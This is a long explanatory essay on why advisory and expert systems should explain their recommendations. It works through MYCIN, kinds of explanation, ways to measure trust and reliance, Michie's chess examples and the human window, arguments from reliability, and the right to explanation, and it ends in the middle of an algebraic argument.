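# Why advisory systems should explain their recommendations, and whether users must be able to follow the reasoning

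## What is an advisory system, and what counts as an explanation?

An advisory system is a computer program that recommends a conclusion or an action to a person, who decides whether to accept it. For example, a program might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor or advise a loan officer to refuse an application. Since the 1970s, the builders of such programs have argued that users should be able to ask for the reasons behind a recommendation and get them. Some have also argued that people must remain able to understand the reasoning even when the advice is good. Both claims have critics, and researchers have since run many experiments on how explanations affect users.

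An advisory system must give advice about a particular case. A credit advisory system, for example, takes in one applicant's income and debts and returns a recommendation about that applicant, whereas a textbook on credit risk gives every reader the same advice. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, wrote of systems that give "tailored advice", citing medical diagnosis, financial planning and legal requirements as examples.

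An advisory system also does not act on its recommendations. If the program turned down the application and sent the letter, the loan officer would have nothing to decide. Whether a program acts depends more on how people set it up than on how capable it is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision for AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as clicking buttons or running code. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. Their scale has five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the long-term planning, and the agent carries out none of its own suggestions without approval. When the user is an observer, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent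 makes all the decisions and the user watches. Advisory systems sit at the operator end. The approver role is harder to place, because the agent needs the user only when it gets stuck, and most decisions go through without anyone weighing them.

### The parts of an expert system

Much of the early work on explanation concerned expert systems, which are advisory systems that apply if-then rules to the facts of a case. Buchanan writes in *Expert Systems* that organisations used them for jobs such as assessing the risk of insuring large commercial clients, helping to manage chemotherapy, and working out which requests fell under the exceptions to the US Freedom of Information Act. He adds that people used them more as "intelligent assistants" than as replacements for experts. Donald Michie, a machine-intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, made explanation part of the definition. In *Current Developments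 in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) wrote that a program that decides well but cannot explain itself in terms an expert can relate to may be valuable software, but is not an expert system.

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the program's knowledge of its subject, mostly as rules, and the inference engine applies those rules. The system also needs the facts of the case, which the user supplies and the program adds to as it works.

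An invented loan adviser shows how the parts fit together. Its knowledge base has two rules:

- Rule 1: if monthly debt repayments exceed 40% of monthly income, then the repayment burden is high.
- Rule 2: if the repayment burden is high and the applicant has held the current job for less than a year, then advise refusal.

The applicant earns £3,000 a month, would owe £1,350 a month with the new loan, and started the current job eight months ago. In the cycle Michie describes, the engine finds the rules whose "if" part matches the facts, selects one, and carries out its "then" part, which may record a new fact. Repayments would take 45% of income, so Rule 1 matches and the engine records that the burden is high. On the next cycle Rule 2 matches, and the program advises refusal.

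This is forward chaining, from facts to conclusion. An engine can also run the same rules backwards. It starts with the goal of deciding whether to advise refusal and searches for a rule that would settle it, which is Rule 2. Because Rule 2 requires the repayment burden, the engine turns to Rule 1, and only then asks the officer for the income and repayment figures. MYCIN worked mainly this way, so a session with it consisted largely of questions to the doctor.

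Buchanan calls the separation of specialised knowledge from inference methods the main organising principle of these systems. This separation matters for explanation because a program can display a rule that stands by itself. After a case, the program can pick out the few rules it used from the knowledge base.

Developers build a learned classifier from past cases with known outcomes, rather than from hand-written rules. They might take 50,000 old loans, with the ones that went bad marked, and run a training procedure that adjusts a formula until its outputs fit those outcomes. Sometimes the result is still readable. The ID3 algorithm, which Michie favoured, turns labelled examples into a decision tree, which is equivalent to a set of nested if-then statements. Many other classifiers consist of thousands or millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a reason that a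 loan officer would recognise. A large language model (LLM) is a much bigger network of such weights, trained on text, that generates its output a word or part of a word at a time. The officer can paste in an application and ask in ordinary English what to do, and the LLM produces both the recommendation and any explanation of it as text.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the officer now asks why. People use the word "explanation" for at least four different replies.

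A trace explanation lists the rules and facts that led the program to its advice. For the loan, it would read: "Repayments are 45% of income, which is above 40%, so the burden is high. The burden is high and the applicant has been in the job for eight months, so advise refusal." The program needs only a record of its own steps to produce this, and the officer can check each step against the file. If the true income is £3,600, the ratio falls to 37.5%, Rule 1 no longer applies, and the program's reasoning no longer supports refusal. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a survey of the field, treats the program's strategy separately, such as why it looked at affordability before job history, although explaining that strategy still means describing what the program did.

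The trace gives the officer no reason to accept Rule 1, or its threshold of 40%. A justification supplies the reason from knowledge of the subject. Borrowers who owe that much of their income have little left over when a bill arrives or their pay drops, and people in new jobs may be more likely to lose them, so the combination makes missed payments likely. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares the difference to baking, where one can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder. Southwick gives a medical example, a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. The rule looks baffling until one learns that the drug discolours young children's teeth. A program can apply the rule correctly without that fact, but the person taking the advice is worse off not knowing the reason. For example, an officer who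 knows why Rule 2 mentions time in the job can see that it fits badly when the applicant has only transferred between two branches of the same firm.

Suppose the bank uses a classifier instead of rules. It estimates a 31% chance of default, and the bank's program advises refusal above 20%. There are no rules to list, so a separate procedure probes the classifier afterwards to estimate which inputs mattered. One simple method replaces one input at a time with an average applicant's value and records how far the estimate falls. The estimate falls to 17% with an average repayment ratio, 25% with an average time in the job, and 28% with an average postcode. The post hoc explanation lists these falls as 14 percentage points for repayment ratio, 6 for time in the job, and 3 for postcode.

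Such a list can be useful, and the officer may well object that postcode should not have counted at all. But it doesn't show how the classifier combined the inputs or explain why any of them should be relevant to default. The figures also depend on the comparison, so measuring them against the average *successful* applicant would change them even if the classifier and the advice stayed the same.

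A narrative explanation is a rationale in ordinary prose. An LLM might write that the applicant is already stretched, and that eight months in a job is a thin cushion if anything goes wrong. This seems to be both a trace and a justification, and it is the easiest of the four to read. The main worry about prose explanations, that they may not match what the program does, is older than LLMs. Swartout described "canned text", sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. The programmer can change the code without changing the sentences, so they can end up describing the old code. If the bank tightened the limit in Rule 1 to 35%, the stored explanation would still cite 40% until somebody corrected it. An LLM writes new sentences for each case, which avoids outdated text but does not guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually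 produced the advice.

The four overlap in practice. A bank could pass the trace from its expert system to an LLM for rewriting, and the officer would get a narrative based on a trace. An LLM's rationale is also post hoc whenever the model writes it after determining the advice. So it helps to ask where an explanation came from, as well as what it looks like on the screen.

### Trust, reliance and how to count them

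Whether explanations help depends on what they are meant to change. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), human-factors research treats trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do with the advice. A loan officer might distrust the program and still follow its advice, because the queue is long and every override needs a form.

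In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they doubted AI systems' competence, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, yet relied on them heavily. This finding is based on what students said, and it doesn't show that trust and reliance are unrelated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a scale of trusting beliefs and intentions were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used its explanations somewhat more and the underlying evidence somewhat less, but the scores accounted for only about 7% and 8% of the variation in those two habits. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for recording people's decisions.

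Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Suppose the loan adviser makes 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, and 80 are right. The officer follows 76 of those 80 and rejects the other 4, which is under-reliance. The officer also follows 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, which is overreliance, and rejects the other 8, deciding those correctly.

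| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer follows the advice | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Officer rejects the advice | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Error rate | Under-reliance: 4/80 = 5% | Overreliance: 12/20 = 60% | |
| Correct final decisions | 76 | 8 | Joint accuracy: 84% |

The officer followed most of the bad advice. This is hard to see from joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, because bad advice is uncommon. Joint accuracy is still 84%, higher than the 80% the officer would get by accepting every recommendation.

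An experiment that reports only joint accuracy can also miss changes in reliance. If a more persuasive style of explanation led the officer to follow all 80 right recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, joint accuracy would still be 84%, but under-reliance would have fallen to zero and overreliance would have risen to 80%. The bank would be worse off if the program's mistakes were the costly ones.

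The table also leaves out what the officer would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance. Ten scored final decisions, as the table does, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten used measures that depend on the answer a person gave before seeing any advice. Most of the experiments collected that answer anyway, by having participants judge the case, showing them the advice, and then letting them revise.

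The choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose the officer's own first judgement was right in 78 of the 100 cases. In 7 of the 12 cases of overreliance, the officer had already made the same mistake as the program, and in the other 5 the officer switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. In all 8 cases where the officer rejected bad advice, the first answer was right. The officer therefore had the right answer before seeing wrong advice in 13 cases and kept it in 8, a "relative self-reliance" of 62%. The matching figure for good advice, "relative AI reliance", is how often the officer corrected a wrong first answer after seeing right advice, which was 11 times out of 15, or 73%.

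Even overreliance has no fixed denominator. One formula that Raees and Papangelis give counts only the cases where the advice changed a person's right answer to a wrong one, and divides them by all the cases where the person and the program initially disagreed. For this officer, that formula gives 18% (5 out of 28), compared with 60% in the table for the same 100 decisions.

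## Why did the builders of expert systems say a program must justify its advice?

Much of the original case for explanation comes from medicine, where it started with a program that already gave good advice. In 1973 Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed his group's work on a program for acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* (1971) reports that a similar program reached the same decisions as expert clinicians in about 90% of test cases. Gorry still thought the method could not be the sole basis of a program for helping clinicians with kidney disease. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, call his essay a landmark and say it greatly influenced their work on MYCIN.

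The method was decision analysis, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total. In an invented example, the program estimates a 30% chance that a patient's urinary tract is blocked. On a scale from 0 to 100, experts value operating at 90 if there is a blockage and 60 if there isn't, and waiting at 20 if there is a blockage and 95 if there isn't. Operating scores 69 (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60) and waiting scores 72.5 (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 95), so the program recommends waiting. It would recommend operating if the chance of a blockage were above one in three.

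A doctor who asks why can see this arithmetic, but it includes nothing the doctor has observed in the patient. If the patient has had kidney stones, the doctor can't tell whether the 30% already accounts for them. A rule such as "if the patient has had kidney stones and is passing no urine, suspect a blockage" shows which facts the advice depends on, so a doctor who knows that the patient never had stones can correct the mistake.

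Gorry hoped that the newer techniques of artificial intelligence, which reason with statements as well as numbers, would produce a more useful program. He thought explanation was one of the main problems researchers would have to solve first. He wrote that if experts were to use and improve the program directly, it had to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand. It had to identify the steps and facts it used so that the expert could correct them. Users also had to be able to find out easily what information the program contained about a subject.

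Gorry was writing about experts who would help improve the program. Buchanan and Shortliffe extended his demand to doctors who would only consult it, and they recall that the need seemed "immediately intuitive". But an expert improving a program uses an explanation to look for a bad rule to change, while a doctor with a sick patient uses it to decide whether to follow one recommendation. The case for explaining advice to doctors therefore needs its own reasons.

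### Five reasons for explaining

MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for programmers. Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code of the rule the program was evaluating. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would give doctors a partial justification for the program's questions. They later developed this into the WHY and HOW commands, which let users trace the program's reasoning.

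By 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe had five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders need to understand the knowledge base to maintain it, and users need to understand it to use the program well. Debugging matters because developers add to a knowledge base bit by bit. For example, if a developer adds a rule to the loan adviser that counts rent as a debt repayment, the program may start refusing tenants it used to approve. The trace would show that rent had pushed them over the 40% limit.

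One reason to educate users is that people who feel they learn something from a program are likely to use it again. Potential users and their managers will accept a program only if they find its conclusions reasonable. Buchanan and Shortliffe argue that they will be more likely to trust it on new cases if they see how it handles several test cases and approve of the process. They also need to see that it responds to differences between cases. Explanations are also meant to persuade users that the program's conclusions are correct.

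A single kind of explanation won't serve all five purposes. A programmer looking for an error may want to see every step, including those in which the program updates its own records. Swartout found such steps in a medical program's explanations and thought them more likely to confuse a physician than to help. A student needs justifications for the program's rules and can't be expected to supply them. Shortliffe and Fagan (1982), in *Expert Systems Research*, report that MYCIN's rules, which came without justifications, were good enough for excellent advice but seriously deficient when their colleague William Clancey used them to teach medical students.

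### Cases outside the program's expertise

Swartout's further reason is that explanations can show users when they are pushing a program beyond its expertise. Each expert system covers a narrow field and relies mostly on rules of thumb, which work in most cases but can fail in unusual ones. Developers can guard against some misuse in advance, for instance by having a program for treating adults display a stored message when somebody enters an infant's age. But this works only for limits the developers thought of.

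Swartout's example was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Several conditions make patients more sensitive to it, including high blood calcium, low potassium and a recent heart attack. In one version, the program's explanation of how it anticipated poisoning listed the findings it considered, which were high calcium and low potassium. A doctor whose patient had just had a heart attack could see from this list, but not from the recommended dose alone, that the program had not allowed for the heart attack.

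But the doctor has to know that a recent heart attack matters to notice that the list omits it. A reader without medical training could miss this. The user also has to ask for the explanation, and the user Swartout describes is already suspicious of the advice. The argument from limited scope is therefore much stronger for experts using a program in their own field than for people who consult it because they know little about the subject.

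### The argument from responsibility

Shortliffe and Fagan list five questions that physicians ask about a new system:

- Do they need it?
- Will it help without being dogmatic?
- Does it justify its recommendations so that they can judge them for themselves?
- Is it fast and easy to use?
- Does its design make them feel comfortable?

On the question about justification, Shortliffe and Fagan say that doctors are highly trained people who won't hand over their decisions to a program, however well its developers have validated it. That is a claim about what doctors will tolerate. Buchanan and Shortliffe add a moral claim, that physicians have a moral and legal responsibility for the consequences of their actions and so must understand why a recommendation is appropriate. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

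1. The user answers for the decision.
2. Nobody can properly answer for a decision whose basis they cannot assess.
3. Users can assess the basis of a recommendation only if the program shows it to them.
4. Therefore, the program must show users the basis of its recommendations.

Buchanan and Shortliffe do not state step 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Whether users are responsible for their decisions depends on the setting. Doctors clearly were, although Shortliffe and Fagan thought it would take years to settle the legal implications of using, or failing to use, such a program. A bank could choose to take responsibility for every loan its officers refused on a program's advice. The officers would then not need reasons to defend the refusals, though the applicants might still want them.

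Schmidt, Baum and colleagues give a reason for keeping the responsibility with the user in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022). They argue that using AI systems can leave gaps in moral responsibility, and that closing these gaps often requires a person who is directly responsible for the particular decision. They say this person must have an explanation of the recommendation available. The first step is therefore a proposal about how to organise decisions as well as a description of how hospitals already work.

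The second step is the most doubtful. Doctors act on blood tests without knowing the chemistry behind them, and they can defend this by citing the tests' record of accuracy. A doctor could arguably defend following a program in the same way. One reply is that the doctor has to answer for the present patient, and the record only covers past cases. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time, but most of its errors involve patients with two infections at once. A doctor treating such a patient can't justify following the program by citing the 95% figure.

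This reply shows that the doctor needs grounds for thinking the record applies to this patient, but a clear statement of which patients the developers tested the program on might be enough, even if the doctor can't follow the program's reasoning. So if "assess the basis" means having good grounds for relying on the advice, the second step is convincing, but the program might meet that requirement without explaining anything. If it means being able to check the reasoning, the step supports Buchanan and Shortliffe's conclusion but also seems to rule out relying on blood tests.

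A hospital that adopted the stricter reading and insisted on reasoning its doctors could check might also have to accept less accurate advice. London notes in a 2019 essay that the most powerful machine-learning techniques often gain accuracy by sacrificing access to the knowledge inside the machine.

Step 3 is too strong, because the user can sometimes supply the reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London says that either the system or the expert relying on it could provide the justification. In Swartout's informal trials in 1979, for example, medical students and fellows ran the digitalis program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer himself. When one of them asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout replied that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

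A cardiologist who had both facts in mind could have justified the dose reduction without asking. The person in the trial needed to be told, and the program's explanation routines could not answer questions of that kind. The argument therefore supports giving explanations on request, when users cannot find good reasons of their own. The obvious example is when a user disagrees with the program, which is the case Schmidt and colleagues use to support their view. A doctor who would have kept the dose unchanged has to work out whether the program accounted for something the doctor missed, or the doctor considered something the program left out.

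### Persuading and informing

Buchanan and Shortliffe say that persuading users, like winning their acceptance, requires letting them see the program's knowledge and reasoning. Persuading users conflicts with informing them mainly when the advice is wrong. When the advice is right, the facts that support it are also good reasons to follow it.

Suppose the surgeon in Swartout's example had cancelled the operation and nobody had told the program. If the program's explanation mentioned the surgery, the doctor could see the mistake and keep the dose as it was. An explanation such as "Too much digitalis is poisonous, and a temporary reduction is the cautious choice" could be true and might well convince a worried doctor, but it would not help the doctor discover that the reason for the reduction no longer existed.

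Accuracy alone doesn't remove the conflict. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) say an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if people are to trust it. They also describe a program that plans its explanations to achieve explicit goals, including persuading the user to do something. Their example is an adviser for programmers that recommends replacing the LISP command SETQ with SETF.

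To persuade the programmer, the planner looks for an aim that the programmer shares, in this case making the code easier to maintain. Its knowledge base records many differences between the two commands, and it selects the one that relates to this aim. SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to a wider range of storage locations. This reason is accurate and relevant, but a planner built to persuade could use the same kind of selection to leave out a good reason against the change without producing a false sentence.

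Persuasion is not always objectionable. A doctor who rejects correct advice may harm the patient, and giving the doctor reasons to reconsider is a legitimate way to prevent that. Persuasion becomes a problem when developers judge explanations by how often users follow the advice. By that measure, the vague sentence about caution would score higher than the one that mentioned the cancelled surgery.

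Southwick proposes a better measure, the user's ability to act on a conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations may make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to reject it. Yet one of his own reasons for explanation is to convince users when a system produces an unexpected result. Such a result may be an insight or a mistake, and a developer can't know in advance which the user will see.

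### Which reasons could an experiment refute?

Most of the reasons are at least partly predictions about what happens when people see explanations, and researchers could test them by comparing advice that comes with an explanation to advice that doesn't.

| Reason | What it predicts | What researchers could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Users learn how the program behaves | Whether they can predict its advice on a new case |
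| Debugging | Developers find faults more easily | Time taken to find a planted error |
| Education | Users learn the subject and come back | Test scores without the program, and repeat use |
| Acceptance | More people are willing to use the program | How many adopt it in their daily work |
| Persuasion | Users follow more recommendations | Share of recommendations they follow |
| Limited scope | Users notice when a case doesn't suit the program | Share of wrong advice they reject on such cases |

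The argument from responsibility is different because no experiment can settle whether it is fair to blame doctors for following advice they could not assess. But the argument also depends on whether seeing the basis of a recommendation enables people to assess it, and experiments can test that. If doctors who saw explanations were no better at telling right advice from wrong, the explanations would not equip them to answer for their decisions. Anyone who accepted the moral claim would then have to find another way to equip them, perhaps by giving them more time or better information about the program's past errors.

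The builders had little evidence for their predictions at the time. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. MYCIN's developers admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they had relied on their intuitions and could not prove explanations would make a difference without controlled studies in a clinic. They later surveyed physicians, who ranked explanation as the most important requirement, but the survey shows only what physicians said they wanted.

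MYCIN's history is also evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Shortliffe and Fagan report that in one comparison, evaluators who did not know which recommendations came from the program rated MYCIN's as equal to or better than those of five infectious-disease experts. MYCIN could also explain its reasoning. Yet doctors never used it routinely in patient care, and its developers did not try to introduce it because they expected doctors to reject it for practical reasons. Most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. A consultation could also take 30 minutes to an hour, much of which would have been spent typing in laboratory results that were already on other computers.

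This weakens one of the developers' arguments for the prediction about acceptance. It does not refute the prediction itself, because explanations could make a program more acceptable without making it acceptable enough. The developers had been convinced that doctors rejected earlier programs based on statistics largely because those programs did not explain their advice. But if MYCIN's practical problems were enough to keep it out of use, similar problems might have kept doctors from accepting the earlier programs too. For their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer chemotherapy, the developers kept working on explanations but also cut the doctor's time at the terminal to between five and seven minutes. The session replaced a form that the doctor would otherwise have filled in by hand.

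## Must users understand advice that is usually right?

MYCIN's developers wanted explanations partly because their program could be wrong. Michie argued that people should be able to follow a program's reasoning even when its answers are excellent. He made the case with two chess programs.

### Two chess programs

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played a single chess endgame, king and queen against king and rook. Michie (1985) explains in *Human Window on the World* that Thompson, who had no complete set of rules for playing this endgame, had the machine work out what to do in each of the four million possible positions.

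The machine worked backwards from the end of the game. Such a procedure first marks the positions in which the queen's side has already won, by checkmate or by capturing the rook. It then marks every position from which the queen's side can move directly to one of these. It also marks a position with the rook's side to move if every legal move leads to a marked position. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to mark, recording how many moves each win takes. The best defence is the move that delays defeat longest. Thompson stored the best moves in an enormous look-up table, so during a game the program only had to look up the current position and play the listed move.

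Chess masters at the meeting played the side with the queen, from positions that the table listed as wins for that side, but could not beat the program. Its defence looked bizarre to them. Thompson could only answer "It's in the table" when a master asked why the program had made a particular move.

He had no better answer to give. He could truthfully have said that every other move lost sooner, but a master would have had to work through a huge number of continuations to confirm it. The table contained no principles, such as keeping the rook close to the king, that a person could learn and apply. Thompson kept going, and by the mid-1980s, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases*, he had finished his tables for five-piece endgames.

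Unlike Thompson's program, Ross Quinlan's had rules, but a chess master still couldn't follow it. Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, wrote ID3, the decision-tree algorithm from the first section, and applied it to the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The program had to determine whether the rook's side could make a move that would let it capture the knight or give checkmate whatever the knight's side replied. Michie reports that masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

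Quinlan described each position by 49 attributes and gave ID3 a training set of 715 examples. ID3 produced a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The best program he could write by hand was equally accurate, but it took him months and ran at a fifth of the tree's speed. Yet a chess master who looked at the tree found it "completely opaque", and Michie stresses that the master could not make even slight sense of it.

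Quinlan's program could still have given a perfect trace explanation by listing each test it applied to the position and the result, and the master could have confirmed every one on the board. But the tests together would not have formed an idea about chess. Michie's laboratory found the same problem with other chess material, and its industrial partners found it in process control and in diagnosing faults on circuit boards.

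### The human window

These programs fell outside what Michie called the human window, the range of representations that people can follow and check mentally. The window is limited by how much people can remember and how much they can calculate. Thompson's table needs almost no calculation but far more memory than a person has. A program that is given only the rules of chess and searches millions of continuations stores very little but calculates more than anyone could repeat. People rely on a stock of familiar patterns and a little calculation. Quinlan's tree was small compared with Thompson's table, but it wasn't made of patterns that a master would recognise.

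Michie would test whether a set of rules fits the window by asking an expert whether the rules make sense to her and whether she can check them in her head. His earlier paper, *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982), listed intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, alongside making information more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper and faster to deliver.

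He was worried because opaque programs were such good value. A company that could get a fast, accurate program in 34 seconds had little reason to pay for months of skilled work. A two-year study his group had just finished for the European Economic Community found that some control software written by hand was already too opaque to be safe, and automatic methods would cheaply produce more of it.

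Michie wrote that "a black box can be tolerated" in some applications. His examples of where it could not were control software for nuclear power stations and NORAD, the North American missile-warning system. Ireson-Paine (2024), in *The Importance of Explainability*, quotes the reason from a 1984 book by Michie and Rory Johnston, who warned that computer systems outside the human window would become impossible to control. In many uses this would only be frustrating, but in warning systems and power stations it could lead to "major crisis".

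The argument depends on the job of people in a control room, which is to keep a dangerous system under control by noticing when it is going wrong and overruling it. To notice, they have to compare what the system is doing with what it should be doing. They can't do this if they can't follow the system, and then their authority to overrule it is of little use. This failure is more serious for a missile-warning officer, who might help start a war, than for a chess player, who would lose a game.

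The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 supports his view. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing coolant and cut back the emergency water supply. They needed to know what the light indicated.

But people can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing how the system made it. Ireson-Paine mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported that American missiles were coming. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm without tracing the fault, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the handful of missiles on his screen. He used his knowledge of nuclear strategy to catch the error, whereas Michie would have operators rely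 on understanding the system. Operators therefore need some independent way to test a system's output, and following its reasoning is one of several.

Michie thought programs could be made readable without performing worse. He proposed breaking a large problem into smaller ones, having the computer learn a separate rule for each, and arranging the rules in a hierarchy. WILLARD, a program that forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States, had 30 such modules, on average four levels deep. Its developers used about 140 examples out of some nine million possible situations. WILLARD could explain its reasoning in full, and it compared favourably with the national storm forecasting centre on a number of test cases. A similar program for diagnosing faults in large electrical transformers agreed with its expert in all 30 test cases. In another project, a plant pathologist replaced his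 own rules for soybean diseases with a computer's. The tests were small, but they show that rules learned by a machine don't have to be as opaque as Quinlan's tree.

### The argument from reliability

Michie's critics can point to medicine, where doctors have long followed advice that nobody could explain. London's 2019 essay centres on this point. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood since the middle of the twentieth century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Both drugs helped patients anyway. A clinical trial tests a drug by comparing people who take it with people who don't, so the result is just as valid if nobody knows why the drug works.

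London also warns that a persuasive theory can get in the way of finding out whether a treatment works. For example, in the 1980s doctors gave many patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these are a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, but a large trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. An advisory system that recommended those drugs and gave the accepted reason would have passed both of Michie's tests.

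If making a diagnostic program explainable makes it less accurate, more patients will be misdiagnosed. Suppose a hospital has to choose between an opaque program that diagnoses 95% of cases correctly and a readable one that diagnoses 90% correctly. Out of 10,000 patients, the readable program would misdiagnose 500 more. It would be hard to persuade those 500 that the hospital chose correctly because their doctors could follow the program's reasoning. WILLARD suggests that a hospital won't always face this choice, but when it does, anyone who insists on the readable program has to explain what benefit justifies the additional misdiagnoses.

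Human experts can't always explain themselves either. Some of the evidence comes from Michie's laboratory, which tested how well experts could put their skills into words and found that the more complex the skill, the more of it was intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert. Michie concluded that programmers should get knowledge from experts through examples instead of asking them for rules. Hospitals let experienced doctors act on judgements they can't fully put into words, largely because those doctors have good records. A critic can fairly ask why a program with a better record should have to meet a stricter standard.

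Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a general theory called computational reliabilism. In their view, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program comes from a reliable process, whether or not anyone understands how it works. They look for evidence of reliability in how developers verified and validated the program, how it behaves when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and what experts know about the field. They also object that using a second algorithm to explain the first only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the second is trustworthy.

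They say that reliability justifies believing the result but is not enough to justify acting on it. A program might predict correctly that an operation offers a patient the best chance of surviving five years. But the patient may prefer a shorter life without the operation's side effects, and no record of accurate predictions can settle whether to operate. The doctor and patient still have to deliberate, but they can do so without knowing how the program arrived at its prediction.

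### What a good record leaves out

Advice that has usually been right may become unreliable when conditions change. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. But a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

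In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them as emergencies and often put them straight into intensive care. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that lowered it. The researchers thought the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others they didn't know about, so they decided it was too risky to use.

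London's answer to this kind of case is that regulators should limit each program to the tasks for which somebody has tested it, and nobody had tested the neural network for deciding whom to send home. A proper trial of that use could have exposed the problem, but only by harming patients with asthma. The researchers saw the risk before they treated anyone because they could read the rule.

A track record is also weaker evidence for software than for a drug. Aspirin is the same chemical today as it was in 1950, so the old evidence still counts. A company can replace the model behind an advisory system overnight, and the record then describes a program that nobody uses. Hospitals can deal with this by testing each new version and auditing a sample of its decisions. That works when the program handles many cases and the hospital soon learns which answers were right.

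Counting failures works badly for rare disasters. If a system has handled *n* independent emergencies without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Developers would therefore need about three million emergencies without a failure to show that a reactor's safety adviser fails less than once in a million. They can simulate many of these emergencies, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation. This supports Michie's distinction better than the size of the disaster alone does. Black boxes are easiest to tolerate where failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive, and a nuclear power station meets neither condition.

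Other replies to the reliability argument concern the people affected by decisions. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples refuses a loan and tells the applicant only that its program is right 95% of the time. She has no way to dispute the refusal. If the bank says that her repayments are 45% of her income, she can show that it counted a debt she paid off last year. The bank could partly solve this problem by showing her the data it holds and letting an employee reconsider the case, but if the file has 200 entries, she also needs to know which of them counted against her.

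In *The Right to Explanation*, an essay in political philosophy, Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to look after their own interests when they deal with institutions that have power over them, such as employers and courts. To plan, they need to know the rules, and to challenge mistakes and unfair treatment, they need to know how the institution applied them. The right matters even when the decision is correct. An applicant whom a bank rightly refused a loan may still want to know whether, before reapplying, she should pay off her car loan or wait until she has been in her job for a year.

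Michie wanted the user to understand the program, whereas Vredenburgh is concerned with people who are subject to its results and may never see it. They don't need to follow every calculation, as long as they learn which rules and facts decided their case. The right also has to be weighed against other considerations. If a bank reveals exactly how it detects fraud, it helps fraudsters. A more explainable program that made more mistakes would be unfair to some of the people it was supposed to protect. A later section discusses whether the law recognises such a right.

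### When does overruling the adviser pay?

Accuracy remains the main reason for wanting a person to check advice, and here simple algebra shows what the person has to achieve. Suppose that advice is right with probability *a*. The user wrongly rejects a share *f* of the right advice, and corrects a share *h* of the wrong advice. The final decision is correct when the user keeps right advice or corrects wrong advice, so

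joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

A user who simply defers to the program gets an accuracy of *a*. Checking does better if

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h* > *a*.

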